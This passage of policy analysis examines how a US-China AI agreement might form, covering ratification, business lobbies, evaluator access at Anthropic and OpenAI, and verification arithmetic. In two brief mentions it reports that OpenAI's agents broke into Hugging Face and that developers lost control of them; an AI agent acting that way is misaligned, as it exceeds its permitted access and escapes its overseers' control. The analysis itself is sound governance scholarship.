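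At s = 0.2, Harstad and Kessler's published formula gives five members, but the corrected formula gives three. The corrected formula reaches five only when a state's restraint benefits itself more than nine times as much as it benefits each other state. At s = 1, both formulas give three. Even on the published figures, self-binding adds members only to agreements about domestic harms, where states need a treaty least, while in agreements about a worldwide catastrophe it deepens commitments without adding members.

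Timing makes the argument weaker for AI than for climate change. A government that wants to bind its successors without binding itself needs an agreement that starts after its term ends. For the current American government, that means January 2029, which is too late if Amodei's estimate is even roughly right. China's leaders also have less reason to bind their successors, because they do not alternate in power with an opposition party.

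Trump's own approach is nearly the opposite of self-binding. In November 2026, with two years left in office, he told President Xi Jinping that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

### Who would have to approve it

An American president could enter an AI agreement through a treaty that two-thirds of the Senate approves, a law that both houses of Congress pass, or an executive agreement that needs only the president's signature, which is how President Obama joined the Paris Agreement.

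Köke and Lange's model suggests that a treaty between two states would be harder to ratify than a broad one with the same terms. Suppose both states must ratify a commitment of 2 units, and their negotiators value restraint at 1. The pivotal senator must value it at 0.75 or more. If ten states had to ratify the same commitment, 0.15 would be enough, because approval would secure restraint from ten states instead of two. An AI agreement with few members is easy to hold together in the standard model, but each ratifier gets little in return for approving it.

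An executive agreement avoids that vote, but it could commit the government to limits that American developers have no legal duty to obey, since Congress has passed no law on frontier safety. A president might then sign in good faith and be unable to deliver, which Putnam called involuntary defection. Existing powers, such as those over exports or government purchases, might let the president enforce some of the limits.

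Senate approval would not make the agreement permanent either. Trump took the United States out of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 without asking the Senate. Limits that Congress wrote into domestic law would be harder to undo, because a later president would need Congress to repeal them, though a hostile administration could still enforce them weakly. An agreement backed by a law would therefore probably last longest, but it would also be one of the slowest to put in place.

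In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies treaties, and voters have no say through competitive elections. The leadership could approve an agreement quickly and abandon it just as quickly. American negotiators would struggle to tell whose consent mattered, while their Chinese counterparts could not easily claim that a legislature limited what they could concede. China could still be a difficult partner. Russia's president controlled his parliament when he bargained over Kyoto, and he won more concessions than anyone else.

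The clearest domestic division in late 2026 was inside the American executive. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a cabinet split in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish. An economist interviewed by The Straits Times thought Beijing should negotiate with the friendlier parts of Trump's team before the next summit in December. This situation is much closer to Putnam's account of the Bonn summit than to a game between two unitary states.

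### Developers and limits on their rivals

A company may oppose a limit that applies to it alone but welcome the same limit if its rivals must obey it too. Suppose two developers split a market worth 10 equally, and each spends 4 to keep level with the other, which leaves each with 1. A rule that held both to spending 1 would leave each with 4. A developer that slowed down alone would lose its customers, and both would lose theirs if the rule left out a foreign competitor. On this reasoning, developers would resist a purely American limit more than an international one.

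Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic would unilaterally admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work while letting them keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead.

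A limit of this kind suits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. That motive does not show that the proposal is wrong, and other parts of Amodei's programme are harder to explain by self-interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that included audits, evaluators inside companies and speed limits on self-improving AI systems. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should remain free to go further in most areas and that obeying the new law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted mild federal rules to escape strict state ones would not ask for either provision.

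Other businesses lose from limits no matter who has to obey them. Chip makers can sell to both sides of a race, so an agreement that reduced computing in America and China would lower their sales in both countries. Investors with stakes across the industry are in a similar position.

Of the two versions of Marchiori and colleagues' model, the one in which lobbies pay to influence the decision to join fits AI better. In the other, business lobbies enlarge a coalition only if they don't lobby until the government has joined, and AI companies and their critics were already spending heavily on the 2026 elections. When lobbies can influence the decision to join, an agreement between two states survives an unopposed business lobby that represents up to a third of the benefits from development, but fails above that share. This assumes that governments value contributions as highly as national welfare,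 so a real lobby would probably have to be stronger to prevent an agreement.

Harstad's argument that a treaty protects governments from their lobbies also applies to AI agreements. A developer that has not made safety testing quick and cheap can argue that strict tests would do it serious harm. If an agreement fixed the tests in advance, this argument would not help the developer, and it would have a reason to invest in quicker, cheaper testing. Harstad's argument holds only if developers believe they could not weaken the agreement later.

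### One company's example

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A state that exercised restraint while others did not would also risk falling behind.

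The September proposal began with a much less demanding step. Anthropic promised a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check whether the company followed its own safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Elon Musk, who runs a third developer, replied that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk outlined no policy of his own.

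Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, was narrower. It signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, each for a particular task. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety employee whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise".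 OpenAI replied that such assessments had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but judged that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

So the follower did less than the leader, and it is hard to say how much of even that was due to the leader's example. OpenAI was under pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the week of the announcement. OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House accord, which both companies had signed. Both could have been responding to a common cause, as states that ratify a treaty in the same year can be.

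Admitting evaluators also burdens a company much less than a delay would, and neither company had to build a weaker AI model to do it. It is therefore hardly the kind of sacrifice that convinces followers in Hermalin's model.

Even a costly success among companies would be weak evidence about states. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Governments do not compete for staff in this way. American developers also share courts, customers and a government that could force them all to match the most careful one, whereas no authority has comparable power over the United States and China. Slowing down puts a company's revenue at risk, but a state may think its security is at risk.

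### The American and Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two governments held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

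Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

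Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details of what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November (United Daily News, Taiwan, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026).

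Nothing the two leaders had announced by then required either country to develop AI more slowly than it otherwise would, so the commitments were shallow in Downs and colleagues' terms. The promise about military decisions also built on a 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

It might still be the beginning of a norm. Xi also said in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the evidence would be a government that let a machine decide and felt obliged to explain itself. Other states could endorse the same principle while giving up little, as many states without landmines did when they joined the ban. Such a cascade would add members without restraining the two states that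 matter most.

The incident channel could affect what each government believes about the danger. If one government warned the other of an incident, the other would learn that its rival's developers also had trouble controlling their systems, which might make restraint seem more valuable to both. But a government that reports an incident also reveals something about its most advanced models, and it may prefer to keep that from a rival.

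Trump's position had changed in two months. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. By November he had lost the House, voters had turned against data centres, and a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director. Domestic alarm could explain the change, but so could a preference for restraint that China shares, since a government that refuses to slow down alone may agree to if its rival does too. Only the terms of an actual agreement and each side's later actions could begin to distinguish between these explanations.

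### When the rival is the greater fear

The best argument against expecting public fear of AI to produce an agreement is that people also fear the other country. Trump expressed both fears at his press conference on 20 November, saying that "Whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins" and that the problem with it was that "it may be too super".

In the earlier example, each of two countries lost 5 by halting its nuclear tests, and each halt was worth 3 to both countries. A country that halted alone lost another 7 to its rival. A country would sign only if it put the chance that the other would secretly cheat at 10 percent or less. The same arithmetic applies to a halt in AI development, and the table shows the highest acceptable chance of cheating for other degrees of each fear.

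| Loss from falling behind | Each halt is worth 3 | Each halt is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10% | 54% |
| 14 | 6% | 35% |
| 100 | 1% | 7% |

Greater fear of the technology always makes a country more willing to sign. If both fears double, the chance of cheating it will tolerate rises from 10 percent to 35 percent. But if falling behind would be a disaster, as Trump's remark implies, even a frightened country needs to be almost certain that its rival is obeying.

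One event can increase both fears. The July break-in at Hugging Face showed that developers could lose control of their agents. It also showed how useful such agents would be to a government that wanted to attack its enemies' computers.

Governments will find it hard to be certain that others are complying with an AI agreement. AI training takes place inside buildings, so checking it is probably more like checking underground nuclear tests than open-air ones, and governments may object to foreign inspectors in their AI laboratories as the Soviet government objected to inspections on its territory. METR's access to Anthropic does not solve this, because China would have little reason to trust an American organisation's word, and METR's evaluators see only what happens in companies that let them in.

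Fear of a rival also affects what countries ask for. Amodei wants coordination with China while the United States keeps its chip export controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Beijing may therefore see a limit on further progress much as it saw the 1963 test ban, as a way to preserve the leaders' advantage.

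It is often unclear whether people who reject a pause do so because they fear a rival would get ahead. Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. A pause that every country obeyed would remove only the first reason. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support such a pause. This question works like the all-or-nothing offer that distinguishes a free rider from a captured government, and it would be useful for governments to answer it too.

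Published treaty proposals deal with rivalry between states in more detail than with domestic politics. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the scale of AI training, ban some research and track chips to verify each other's compliance. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, which leaves open how governments would acquire it.

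Formal models of AI competition that include ratifiers, lobbies or elections appear to be rare. In the best-known race model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), teams can skimp on safety to finish first. More teams, greater enmity between them and better information about each team's progress can all make a disaster more likely. Each team is a single decision-maker, so the model cannot show what happens when a government wants to slow down and its legislature does not.

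The two-country example suggests why that matters even when only two states need to agree. Suppose the American president values each halt at 6 and the pivotal senator values it at 3, and both put the loss from falling behind at 7. If inspections leave a 30 percent chance of secret cheating, the president signs the treaty but the Senate rejects it.
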